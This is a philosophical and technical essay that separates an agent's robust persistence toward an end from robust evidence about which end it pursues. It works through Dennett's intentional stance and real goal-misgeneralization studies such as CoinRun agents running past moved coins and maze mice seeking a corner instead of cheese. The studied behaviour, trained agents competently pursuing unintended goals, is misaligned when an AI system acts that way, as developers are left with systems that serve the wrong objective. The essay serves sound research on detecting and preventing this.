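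Causal robustness is the closest of the four to persistence, because both concern what happens in the world when conditions change. But a causal link can be robust without anything compensating for those changes. For example, dropping a stone makes it fall in both rain and sunshine, though the stone does not adjust to the weather.

Calcott distinguishes three conceptions of robustness: *robust theorems*, *robust detection* and *robust phenomena*. A theorem is robust if it follows from many models with different assumptions. Detection is robust if several independent methods find the same thing, as with Perrin's measurements. Wimsatt also calls this triangulation, after the surveyor's method of locating a distant point by sighting it from different places. A phenomenon is robust if it keeps occurring when conditions change.

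Persistence therefore belongs with robust phenomena, and agreement among kinds of evidence about a goal belongs with robust detection.

People understandably confuse these two kinds of robustness, since the same arithmetic can apply to both. Wimsatt remarks that living things, like theories, gain reliability from having alternative ways of working. Suppose a rat has three routes to its food, and each is blocked one day in five, independently of the others. All three are blocked on 0.8 per cent of days, so that is how often the rat can't reach its food. Likewise, 0.8 per cent is how often the three arguments that each went wrong one time in five would all mislead someone who relied on them.

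"Robust" is used in so many ways that the introduction to *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) proposes using "solid" for the general sense and keeping "robust" for results reached by at least partly independent derivations. The editors still used "Robustness" for the general sense in the book's title because it was more familiar than "Solidity".

### From robust evidence to reality

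Wimsatt treats robustness as a criterion of what is real, not only as a reason to trust a result. We take a table to be real because we find its edges in roughly the same place by sight, touch and hearing, and few illusions could affect all our senses so consistently. For Eronen, robustness gives scientists grounds for belief that can grow stronger over time, as in the earlier example of electrons.

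In another of his examples, Horace Barlow and William Levick recorded signals from single cells in the retinas of cats in the late 1960s. Unlike the others, a few cells responded slowly to light and fired steadily faster as it grew brighter. Barlow and Levick positively identified only three of these among hundreds of cells, and thought it risky to conclude that they had found a separate type.

Decades later, researchers pursuing a different line of work found rare retinal cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, melanopsin. These cells respond to light even when experimenters block all signals from the rods and cones, the eye's ordinary light receptors. Biologists can stain them for the pigment, record from them individually, and study animals that lack the relevant genes. The cells also help explain how the body clock keeps in step with day and night. Eronen thinks these are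 very likely the cells Barlow and Levick found. If so, scientists now have much better evidence that the cells exist than Barlow and Levick had.

Eronen notes that, strictly speaking, the evidence for a thing is robust and not the thing itself, although he calls things robust for ease of reading. He treats robustness as sufficient but not necessary for some justification. For example, a single method may be so reliable that we need no other, and most philosophers believe in conscious experiences although each person seems to have only one kind of access to their own.

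Eronen applies his criterion to properties as well as objects, so it could in principle support the claim that a system really has a certain goal. But the methods must give access to the same property. He drops "definable" from Wimsatt's list of ways a thing can be accessible, because biologists' different definitions of a gene pick out different categories and don't together strengthen the evidence for any one of those categories. Definitions of goal-directedness raise the same difficulty. A rat might get round every barrier to a lever, as Nagel's account requires, and also stop pressing it when the food loses its value, as Dickinson's requires. These results may support one claim about what the rat is after, but they could also show that it has two different properties, both of which people call goal-directedness.

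### Can agreement between models confirm anything?

Some philosophers doubt that robustness confirms anything when the agreement is between models. Lehtinen uses a model of predators and prey to answer a recent version of this objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025). In the model, more predators mean fewer prey, and more prey mean more predators. It follows that anything that kills both in proportion, as fishing might, leaves more prey and fewer predators. The original model also assumed that prey can't hide, but the result still followed when modellers changed that assumption. This seems to give them more reason to think that the link between predators and prey is responsible for the result.

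The difficulty is that a model's implications are a matter of logic. Standard probability theory describes an ideal reasoner who is already certain of every logical truth. If *T* is such a truth, its probability is 1 from the outset, and for any hypothesis *H*

$$P(H \mid T) = P(H)$$

Learning *T* therefore changes no probabilities, so on this view, a proof that the result also holds when prey can hide can't make any hypothesis more probable.

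Lehtinen replies that real modellers aren't ideal reasoners. Before the new derivation, a modeller might have thought there was a 30 per cent chance that the result depended on prey being unable to hide. Afterwards that chance is zero, and the modeller can reasonably be more confident that the result depends on the link between predators and prey. Lehtinen's rules for such changes of confidence apply only if the modeller had some real doubt about the assumption, since modellers don't learn much from removing an assumption that plainly made no difference.

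This seems a fair account of what modellers learn, but Lehtinen concedes that the gain is non-empirical. It strengthens the link between an assumption and a result within a family of models, while any support for claims about real fish has to come, directly or indirectly, from observation. The group-selection models show how much the strength of that link can differ from the support for claims about the real world.

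The objection doesn't apply to agreement among experiments, because the outcome of an experiment isn't a logical truth. No one can work out by logic alone whether a rat will stop pressing a lever after its food has made it ill. However, Lehtinen cites work suggesting that varied experiments may lose their advantage over repeated ones if the repetition reveals enough about how reliable the method is. For example, if bathroom scales show 70.2 kilograms ten times in a row, they are clearly not producing numbers at random.

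Scales that always add two kilograms would give the same wrong reading ten times in a row. *Robust Evidence and Secure Evidence Claims* (Staley, 2004) distinguishes the strength of evidence from the security of the claim that it is evidence. That claim rests on assumptions about the test that could be false. In this case, one assumption is that the scales start from zero. Ten more weighings on the same scales would not test that assumption, but one weighing on a balance with known weights could show that it is false.

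## How do robust persistence and robust evidence differ?

Robust persistence belongs to a system, while evidential robustness belongs to a claim about the system. They also differ in other respects:

| | Robust persistence | Evidential robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | The starting points, obstacles and other conditions that the system meets | The methods of finding out, each with its own assumptions and faults |
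| What stays the same | The end that the system reaches or keeps | The conclusion that the methods support |
| What has the property | The system | A claim, relative to someone's evidence at a given time |
| What failure looks like | The system meets a perturbation within the range and doesn't reach the end | The methods disagree, or a single fault turns out to explain why they agreed |
| What more trials add | Nothing to the persistence itself, only a closer estimate of it | Support at first, then very little once the remaining doubt concerns a fault that all the trials share |

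Eronen defines robustness relative to a scientific community at a certain time. Suppose two teams study the same game-playing agent. Both have films of 1,000 games on familiar levels, and one also has films of games in which familiar objects are in new places. That team may have robust evidence about the agent's goal when the other does not. But the agent's persistence doesn't depend on which team is studying it.

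When a falcon's persistence fails, it visibly misses its prey, but evidence can be weak without anybody noticing. For example, the group-selection models agreed just as closely before Wade found their shared assumptions as they did afterwards, so their agreement didn't reveal the weakness.

### Four combinations

Because the two properties belong to different things, either can be strong or weak whatever the other is.

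A woman gets to her office every working day. She takes the train, a bus when the trains are on strike, or her bicycle when neither is running. Her colleagues have varied evidence that she is travelling to her job. She has a contract, she says she is going to work, and when the firm moved across town she went to the new building. Both her persistence and the evidence about her goal are strong.

A man walks his dog to the same park every evening, even in the rain, and when the council closed the footpath he went round by the road. A friend of his is in the park at the same hour. The man persists robustly towards the park, but someone who sees only the walks has weak evidence about whether he goes to exercise the dog or to see the friend. Seeing a hundred more such walks would not help. Seeing what he does when the friend is away, or asking him, might improve the evidence, but neither would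 make him more persistent.

A man wants to learn the piano. He has bought one, paid for a term of lessons, told his family and written about it in his diary. It is hard to think of one mistake that would explain all of this, so the evidence for his goal is strong. But his persistence is weak. He skips his practice when the weather is fine or football is on television, and by March he has stopped.

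A fly lands beside an open jar of jam. A draught blows it away, and it settles on the curtain and stays there. The fly does nothing to get back to the jam, and one landing gives little reason to think it was after the jam.

### An agent that reaches a coin and a wall

The following example, with invented figures, shows how much robust persistence and robust evidence can differ in a trained agent. It resembles a real experiment by Langosco and colleagues. Each level of a game is a passage with a coin lying against the wall at the far end. The pits, the enemies and the agent's starting point change from level to level. The agent reaches the coin, and therefore the wall, in 98 levels out of 100. If we define persistence simply as the share of levels in which the agent arrives, its persistence is 0.98 towards both the coin and the wall.

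Suppose the coin and the wall seem equally likely to be the agent's goal before the trials, so the odds between them are 1 to 1. We update the odds by multiplying them by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results if the agent seeks the wall divided by their probability if it seeks the coin. A coin-seeker and a wall-seeker of equal skill would be equally likely to produce each of the 100 results, so each level contributes a ratio of 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 1.

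Someone now moves the coin away from the wall in ten new levels. The agent goes to the wall in nine of them and to the coin in the other. Assume that a wall-seeker would go to the wall in such a level with probability 0.9 and to the coin with probability 0.1, and that a coin-seeker would do the reverse. Each visit to the wall multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and the visit to the coin divides them by 9:

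$$\frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.1^9 \times 0.9} = 9^8 = 43{,}046{,}721$$

So ten levels have moved the odds from even to about 43 million to 1 in favour of the wall. Over all 110 levels, the agent reached the wall in 107 (97 per cent) and the coin in 99 (90 per cent), so a reader who saw only these totals might think that it pursued both ends about equally well. The levels that separate the two ends therefore need to be counted on their own.

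### A fault that every level shares

Odds of 43 million to 1 are hard to believe, and they depend on the assumption that the test works. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) makes a similar point about scientific risk assessments, including those for accidents in particle physics experiments. Such an assessment can only give the probability of a disaster assuming that its main argument is correct, so anyone who wants to know how likely the disaster is must also consider how likely the argument is to be wrong.

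In the coin example, the argument assumes that a coin-seeker would see the coin in its new place. But the agent may have learned to recognise coins only against the plain background of the wall. A coin-seeker with this weakness might miss the coin in the new levels and run to the wall, where coins had always been, just as a wall-seeker would.

Suppose that there is a 5 per cent chance of this, and let Λ be the likelihood ratio that we would have if we ignored it. With probability 0.95, a coin-seeker sees the moved coin, and is then Λ times less likely than a wall-seeker to produce the results. With probability 0.05, it does not see the coin, and is exactly as likely as a wall-seeker to produce them. The corrected ratio is

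$$\frac{1}{0.05 + 0.95/\Lambda}$$

The table gives the ratio for an agent that goes to the wall in every level with a moved coin:

| Number of levels | Ratio if the agent can certainly see the coin | Ratio with a 5% chance that it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 81 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 729 | 19.5 |
| 10 | about 3.5 billion | 20.0 |

However many levels we run, the corrected ratio cannot exceed 1/0.05, which is 20. If we start from even odds, a ratio of 20 makes it about 95 per cent likely that the agent seeks the wall. With the correction, the nine visits out of ten in the original example give a ratio of almost exactly 20 instead of 43 million. Three levels would have given a ratio nearly as high.

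The cap exists because the fault would be present in all the levels or in none. Suppose instead that a coin-seeker had a separate 5 per cent chance of missing the coin in each level. It would then go to the wall with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.14. Nine visits to the wall in ten levels would still favour wall-seeking by about 2.2 million to 1. Adding trials reduces the effect of faults that occur independently, but not the effect of a *shared error*, which distorts every trial in the same way.

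*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this kind of problem with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptography. It shows that a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to achieve. Some analyses of numerical tests used in cryptography had ignored such failures and understated the tests' false-negative rate by a factor of up to $2^{80}$.

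They also found that further agreement can lower the confidence we ought to have. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the software that logs the games is broken and records "wall" whatever happens. Three recorded visits to the wall in a row favour wall-seeking by about 67 to 1. After ten in a row the ratio falls to about 36, after thirty to about 5, and after a hundred to almost exactly 1. A real wall-seeker should go to the coin about ten times in a hundred levels, so an unbroken run of wall visits suggests that the log is broken and therefore provides no evidence about the agent's goal.

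These faults in the test for the goal need not affect the agent's persistence. If the log is accurate, the agent went to the wall in nine levels out of ten, whether it was ignoring the coin or couldn't see it. An observer who only wants to predict where it will go in similar levels doesn't need to know which is true.

### A second test

To get past the cap of 20, the experimenter needs a test that would still work if the agent could not recognise a coin away from a wall. One possibility is a level with two walls, where the nearer wall is bare and the coin lies against the farther one, as the agent has always seen it. A wall-seeker would stop at the nearer wall, and a coin-seeker would carry on to the coin.

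This test could also go wrong. Perhaps the agent has to jump a wide gap to reach the farther wall, and there is a 5 per cent chance that it never learned to jump that far. A coin-seeker would then end up at the nearer wall too. If poor jumping and poor coin recognition are independent faults, the chance that the agent has both is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the cap on the combined ratio rises to 1/0.0025 = 400.

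The experimenter might instead have hung the coin from the ceiling halfway along the passage. The new levels would look very different from the earlier ones, but the coin would still be away from the wall. An agent that couldn't recognise the coin on the floor in the middle of the passage couldn't recognise it on the ceiling either, so the chance that both tests mislead would still be 0.05, and the cap would still be 20.

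Most real pairs of tests fall somewhere between. If *q* is the chance that the added test misleads given that the original one does, the cap is

$$\frac{1}{0.05 \times q}$$

This gives 400 when *q* is 0.05, 40 when *q* is 0.5, and 20 when *q* is 1. An experimenter rarely knows *q* and has to estimate it from an understanding of how each test could fail.

Adding a test isn't always the best use of the experimenter's time. If the only other test available had an even chance of misleading, adding it would raise the cap from 20 to 40. Checking the agent's vision instead, by seeing whether it ever reacts to a coin in the open, might reduce the chance of the original fault from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. That would raise the cap to 100 with no new kind of evidence about the goal. Claveau and Grenier give more general grounds for caution. They modelled the principle that more varied evidence gives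 more confirmation, counting evidence as varied if the sources' reliability was independent or if they tested different aspects of the hypothesis. The principle failed in even more circumstances than earlier results had suggested, and they concluded that it is at best a rule of thumb with exceptions.

### Why the two are easy to confuse

Investigators look for both robust persistence and robust evidence by varying one thing and checking whether something else stays the same. Wimsatt's account of robustness brings the two even closer together. Eronen reports that Wimsatt's list of things to vary includes the senses, experimental procedures and models, but also "different sets of microstate conditions", which are detailed arrangements of a system's smallest parts. Swapping a mercury thermometer for an infrared one changes the method, but when the molecules in the water rearrange themselves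 and the temperature stays at 80 degrees, the change is in the system we are measuring. Including both on one list makes it easy to mistake one kind of robustness for the other. Woodward warns against this sort of mistake, and Calcott prevents it by distinguishing robust detection from robust phenomena.

The two are also easy to confuse because one action can serve both purposes. Moving the coin is a perturbation with respect to reaching the coin, because an agent that ran on as before would miss it, and it is also a separating test. Other actions serve only one purpose. A new pit in the passage tests how persistently the agent gets to the far end, but doesn't show what it wants there. Asking the man with the dog why he goes to the park may reveal his goal, but puts no obstacle in his way.

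Claims about persistence also need evidence. Just as people learn about Braithwaite's variancy by deduction or by trials, they have to find out that the agent gets to the wall in 98 levels out of 100. A video, the game's log and an observer's notes might all show that it does. We would then have robust evidence of robust persistence towards the wall, and equally robust evidence of robust persistence towards the coin, but we still wouldn't know which was the goal.

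Someone who overlooks this may count the 100 original levels as 100 independent pieces of evidence that the agent is after the coin. The levels may well be independent tests of its skill, since a lucky jump in one doesn't make the next easier, but they don't help us tell whether the agent is after the coin or the wall. The opposite mistake is to infer reliable success from good evidence of a goal, for example by taking the piano buyer's diary entries as a guarantee that he will practise.

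### Could the evidence make the goal?

Dennett's theory of the mind casts doubt on the assumption, made so far, that an agent's goal is distinct from the evidence for it. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes several ways to predict what something will do. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from the physics of its parts, or we can use its design and expect it to ring at the time it is set for. We can also take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

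Dennett claims that having a particular belief is nothing more than being a system whose best interpretation, meaning the most predictive one, includes that belief. Many philosophers would say only that the intentional stance works on people because they really have beliefs, which the stance helps us discover. Applied to goals, Dennett's claim implies that the agent has the goal of reaching the wall if the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour includes that goal.

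But we also used successful prediction as evidence. We favoured the wall hypothesis because it predicted the agent's choices when someone moved the coin. So on Dennett's theory, when many tests indicate that an agent is after the wall, their agreement may seem to be what the goal consists in, rather than just a sign of it. Robust evidence would then create the fact that it was supposed to reveal.

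Rajcic and Søgaard accept something close to this. They argue that justifying talk of goals in Dennett's way means giving up on measuring goals objectively, because several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

But once we have chosen a hypothesis, its success, like a persistence score, doesn't depend on who measures it. Dennett says that we are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that how well it would succeed, "were one to adopt it", is an objective fact. He imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict people's movements particle by particle. They foresee the exact finger movements with which a stockbroker orders 500 shares by telephone. But they miss a real pattern unless they also see that the broker could have placed the same order with many other movements, and that the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett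 rejects the conclusion that people have beliefs only in the eye of a beholder with limited intelligence, which is close to the conclusion that Rajcic and Søgaard draw.

Because of the words "were one to adopt it", the success of an interpretation in Dennett's sense includes predictions that nobody has made, whereas evidence consists of tests that someone has carried out. Before anyone moved the coin, observers had no evidence that favoured the wall, but it may already have been true that "it is after the wall" would predict the agent better in levels with a moved coin. If so, the later tests only revealed that fact.

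### Patterns that nobody has noticed

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes such a pattern real. He prints several frames of 900 dots each, most of which show five black bars with varying amounts of random noise. Sending someone a frame by listing every dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clear, describing them and then listing the exceptions takes fewer. A pattern exists in the data, he says, if some description is more efficient than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

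We can apply this test to the agent. Suppose that it plays 1,000 levels with the coin away from the wall, and that a record shows 1 when it goes to the wall and 0 when it goes to the coin. The full list takes 1,000 bits. If the agent goes to the wall at random nine times in ten, a good code can reduce the average length per level to about

$$0.9\log_2\frac{1}{0.9} + 0.1\log_2\frac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}$$

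So the whole record takes about 469 bits, plus a few more to state the rule. This saving exists even if nobody has read the record or thought of walls as a possible goal. In that case, the pattern is real by Dennett's standard, even though nobody has any evidence for it.

The objection would succeed if the philosopher Richard Rorty's view were right. As Dennett describes it, Rorty thought that the pattern exists only in the eyes of those who see it, and might have said that people only seem to predict one another well because they all play the same game and encourage each other in it. If so, an agent would have a goal merely because observers agreed that it did. Dennett responds by comparing this to astrology. Astrologers also share an elaborate system of patterns, but nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, only by selling them to others. The moved-coin test is a bet of this sort,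 since the agent may go to the coin regardless of what the observers have agreed.

A critic may still worry that the intentional stance is too easy to apply. Dennett's example is the lectern he is speaking from. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it won't move. He excludes the lectern because we already knew it would do nothing and made up the beliefs and desires to fit. Rajcic and Søgaard give a similar example of a stone that craves cheese. A stone can't move, so it behaves the same whether it is doing its best to reach the cheese or not trying at all.

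They also imagine a mouse in a grid with a black hole where the cheese would have been. Whichever way the mouse moves, it ends up in the hole. They argue that whether we call this mouse goal-directed depends on how we choose to model its situation. That may be true of their measures, but the mouse does not show persistence towards the hole. It reaches the hole from every starting point, but its actions make no difference to the outcome, so it never compensates for anything.

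*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter link between goals and the system, in the form of a unity condition. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many kinds of sensory signal, and no single chemical explanation covers all of these behaviours and nothing else. Saying that the animal wants food unifies them, and so explains something that a mechanistic account would miss. A simple thermostat seems to fail this condition, since a metal strip that bends with the temperature can explain everything it does. On this view, testing a thermostat in more ways cannot give it a goal, because its own workings lack variety.

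Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how much realism Dennett's account commits him to, and proposes another criterion, based on how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as an instance of a given pattern. If the system is a good instance, a short computer program can carry out the interpretation. Like Dennett's saving in bits, the length of the shortest program doesn't depend on whether anyone has written it.

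These replies protect the distinction, but they don't settle which pattern is the goal. McAllister observes that data contain many patterns, and had earlier criticised other philosophers for lacking a coherent way to say which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon in the world. In the agent's original 100 levels, for example, "it goes to the coin", "it goes to the wall" and "it goes to the far end of the passage" all describe the record equally briefly. If a pattern is real whenever it saves bits, all three are real, so we need a further criterion to choose between them.

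### When no fact decides between two goals

Dennett accepts that sometimes nothing will decide between two interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires. In *Real Patterns* he imagines Brown and Jones, who each have a scheme for interpreting a woman called Ella. Both schemes predict her behavior well and mostly agree. When they disagree, sometimes one is right and sometimes the other, with no regularity that would let either person improve his scheme. They might disagree about something as serious as whether she will kill herself. Dennett holds that there may be no deeper fact about which scheme describes her real beliefs, even if Brown turns out to be right on that occasion.

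Something similar could happen with the coin and the wall. Suppose that, when someone moves the coin, the agent goes to the wall in five levels out of ten and to the coin in the other five. Over all 110 levels, "it is after the wall" and "it is after the coin" each make 103 correct predictions, or about 94 per cent. If the agent played another thousand levels with the coin moved and still split its visits equally and without any pattern, we would have strong evidence that neither hypothesis predicts better than the other. On Dennett's view, we might then conclude that there is no fact about which of the two is its goal, even though it would persist towards the far end in the original levels as strongly as ever.

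So on this view persistence and evidence are still distinct, but a question that more evidence seemed likely to settle may have no answer. Dennett denies that this makes the matter subjective, because whether and why there is no fact to find is itself an objective question. Donald Davidson, as Dennett reports, instead compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. The comparison fails for Ella because rival interpretations of her can lead to different predictions, whereas the choice of scale never changes a prediction about whether water will freeze.

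Such ties are more likely in simple systems. Dennett points out that one could disconnect a thermostat from its boiler and use it to control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, because very little about it is specific to temperature. If it could also see people shivering, work out that Winnipeg is cold in December and buy its own fuel, it would be much harder to find another use for it, and fewer interpretations would be satisfactory. He credits the computer scientist John McCarthy with a comparison to coded messages, in which a longer message is less likely to make sense under two unrelated decodings.

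Rajcic and Søgaard prefer to put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch how they behave under different constraints. They think researchers could study features such as persistence this way without first deciding what the agents' goals are. That proposal relies on a difference between what a system does and the goal that someone attributes to it. They also argue that when two mice influence each other's choices, it can become practically impossible to calculate how goal-directed either mouse is, but that a failure to measure something is no evidence that it is absent. This last remark relies on the same difference, because it would make little sense if measurement brought goals into existence.

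Dennett's theory also affects what people can learn by looking inside a system. According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists as a pattern of structures in the brain. Someone who thinks of goals this way could hope to tell whether the agent was pursuing the coin or the wall by inspecting its internal workings, even if its behaviour fitted both. For Dennett, an internal feature represents something only because of its role in regulating what the system does. Suppose researchers found a signal in the agent that became stronger whenever a coin was in view. If the signal never altered where the agent went, Dennett would have no reason to treat it as evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin.

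## What do game-playing agents that pursued the wrong goal show?

The invented agent that ran past its coin has real counterparts. In 2021 and 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained several agents to demonstrate *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. Other researchers have since repeated the experiments, reinterpreted them and examined the internal workings of one of the agents.

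### A coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which also ends the level. Langosco and colleagues normally trained their agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels, and in this experiment the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The trained agent handled these levels competently. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

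Success in training was good evidence of persistence, because the levels varied too much for a memorised sequence of moves to work. But it did not favour the coin as the agent's goal over the wall or the far right, because in training the agent reached all three together. Moving the coin separated it from the other two, and the result was strong evidence against the coin as the goal. The test did not distinguish the wall from the far right, because those still coincided.

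An agent that ignores coins will sometimes bump into one, so collecting a coin occasionally is weak evidence that it pursues them. *Goal Misgeneralization* reports a replication that tested this by making the coin invisible. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent earned almost the same reward as when it could see the coin, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by accident. In a similar comparison, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the moved coin less often than a policy that ignored coins would have, so the coin may have attracted it a little.

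### A wall that the agent can pass through

Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to test whether the agent was pursuing the wall or the far right. They reasoned that an agent pursuing the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. They concluded that it had learned to move right.

This result is stronger evidence against the goal of staying at the wall than against the goal of reaching it. In training, the level ended as soon as the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never learned what to do after arriving. An agent whose goal was only to reach the wall might well have carried on after getting there.

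The permeable wall also can't show whether the agent had a goal. It may have been trying to reach the far right, or it may only have had a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles. In an ordinary level, both would take it to the same place. A level where the only route to the far right began with a long stretch to the left could distinguish the two, because the habit alone wouldn't take the agent along that route. Later writers have sometimes left out this uncertainty. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), for example, describes what the agent learned as "go to the end of the level".

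Langosco and colleagues also found a mismatch between two parts of the agent, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward was still to come. During training, the critic's estimates guide changes to the actor. They compared these estimates across 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. In a typical level with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor kept the agent running.

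Studying only the critic might lead someone to conclude that the agent was pursuing the wall, while watching only its movements might suggest that it was running right. Both methods could be sound, since they measured different parts of the agent. This matters for interpreting newer work on critics. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) describes an agent that practised the game Crafter for 10 billion steps. The researchers changed one item at a time in the agent's observations and recorded the critic's estimates. They found, for instance, that the critic had learned that collecting a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. This is evidence of what the critic has learned about the game, but the CoinRun result shows that the actor may not pursue what the critic rates most highly.

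### What the definition requires

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition has two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new conditions, and on average its paths must satisfy

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

Here τ is a path, and the two sides of the inequality are the probabilities that Orseau and colleagues' agent and device explanations assign to it. This inequality is the part of the definition that requires competent pursuit.

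It doesn't identify the goal. For that, Langosco and colleagues use a further calculation:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

*R* is a reward that the agent might be pursuing, and η(*R*) is how probable it seemed beforehand. As with the red and green balloons, this can't distinguish between two rewards that make the path equally likely, so an agent can meet the definition of goal misgeneralization even if nobody can tell which goal it is pursuing. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives may explain the behaviour in their experiments, and say that showing that one plausible unintended objective exists is enough for their purposes.

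The definition also leaves "little reward" vague, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. It isn't clear, for example, whether an agent that collected half the moved coins would qualify.

*Goal Misgeneralization* also requires that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new conditions. Provisionally, an agent counts as capable of a task if it would need only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with the training needed to learn it from scratch. The unintended goal only has to be consistent with the agent's behaviour, so more than one goal may qualify. The agent doesn't have to represent any of them internally.

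### Keys that open nothing

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent walks through a maze, collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each key opens one chest, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. With five keys and ten chests, for example, every key can be used to earn a reward, so an agent that collects all the keys and visits some chests will do well.

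The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the inventory, a corner of the screen that showed the keys it already had.

Collecting keys had been a means to opening chests, and the agent kept doing it when it no longer helped. The agent also tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory, which brought it no closer to a chest or a new key. These attempts suggest that anything that looked like a key attracted it. But the agent also opened chests, so "it was after keys" is only a rough description. Langosco and colleagues describe its objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

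### How many levels must separate the ends?

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin moved in some of the levels. Moving it in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization, and moving it in more reduced it further. In the replication, an agent trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level went on to collect coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never seen one.

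In a less encouraging experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. After training, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. They repeated the training with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Performance improved as the region grew, but the mouse still relied on location until the region was quite large.

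Abdel Sadek and colleagues built simpler versions of these games and varied the share of levels that separated the intended goal from the unintended one. With ordinary training, agents in the cheese-and-corner maze and in the game of keys and chests pursued the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of the levels separated the two. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish and the dish was the unintended goal, 1 per cent was enough to prevent this. So the 2 per cent that worked in CoinRun isn't a general threshold.

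They also tried a method that estimates the agent's *regret* in each level, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own, and concentrates training on levels where regret is high. A mouse that ignores the cheese has little regret when the cheese is in the corner, but a lot when it is elsewhere. In the cheese-and-corner maze, every version of this method produced cheese-seeking mice when only 1 per cent of the original levels separated the goals, and some versions worked with fewer. The method can fail if it never finds a level that separates the goals or if its estimates of regret are poor. In the game of keys and chests, one version did worse than ordinary training because its estimates were poor.

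### Inside the mouse's network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of Langosco and colleagues' mice. During training, its cheese was somewhere in a five-by-five-square region in the top right corner. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged. It went to the cheese in roughly 71 per cent of them, so "it goes to the corner" would describe this mouse's behaviour poorly.

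Three distances helped predict the mouse's choice: from the corner to the cheese, from the fork to the cheese in a straight line, and from the fork to the cheese along the maze's path. Together they predicted it correctly 82.4 per cent of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even when the team controlled for the path length, which suggests that cheese attracted the mouse when it was visually close, even if a wall lay between them. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that the maze determines which. The results also seem compatible with a single rule that weighs the cheese against the corner according to distance.

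They then looked at the network's intermediate calculations. About halfway through the network, these form 128 grids of numbers, 11 of which track the position of the cheese. To test whether these 11 grids affected the mouse's choices, the team replaced their contents with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Changing a single number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse towards a spot the team chose.

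Dennett would accept this sort of internal evidence, because the grids help regulate what the mouse does. It supports the claim that the mouse steers partly by the cheese, and it could not have come from a mistake in sorting the 5,000 mazes. But moving the actual cheese redirected the mouse more effectively than editing the grids, so other parts of the network must respond to cheese too. The 11 grids also don't explain what draws the mouse to the corner.

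A simpler policy can be easier to inspect. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of tests that a person can read. The agent was trained on a small task in which the goal square was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task but was evidently not a general rule for finding the goal, so reading it can expose the problem before anyone moves the goal square. It is less clear that the agent had the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues argue that without varied training, agents tend to memorise a sequence of actions, so this one may have learned a route without learning to seek a destination.

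### Lost skill or a different goal?

A low score can reflect a lack of skill, as it might for the language models in cluttered grids. A change in conditions can also take away a skill that an agent had. In a presentation of their work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of a CoinRun agent whose view they corrupted by changing the image's contrast.

*Goal Misgeneralization* shows both kinds of failure in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it didn't know at the start. During training, it often had a partner, a program that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past the obstacles, even though it could observe that it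 was losing points, and did far worse than an agent that moved at random.

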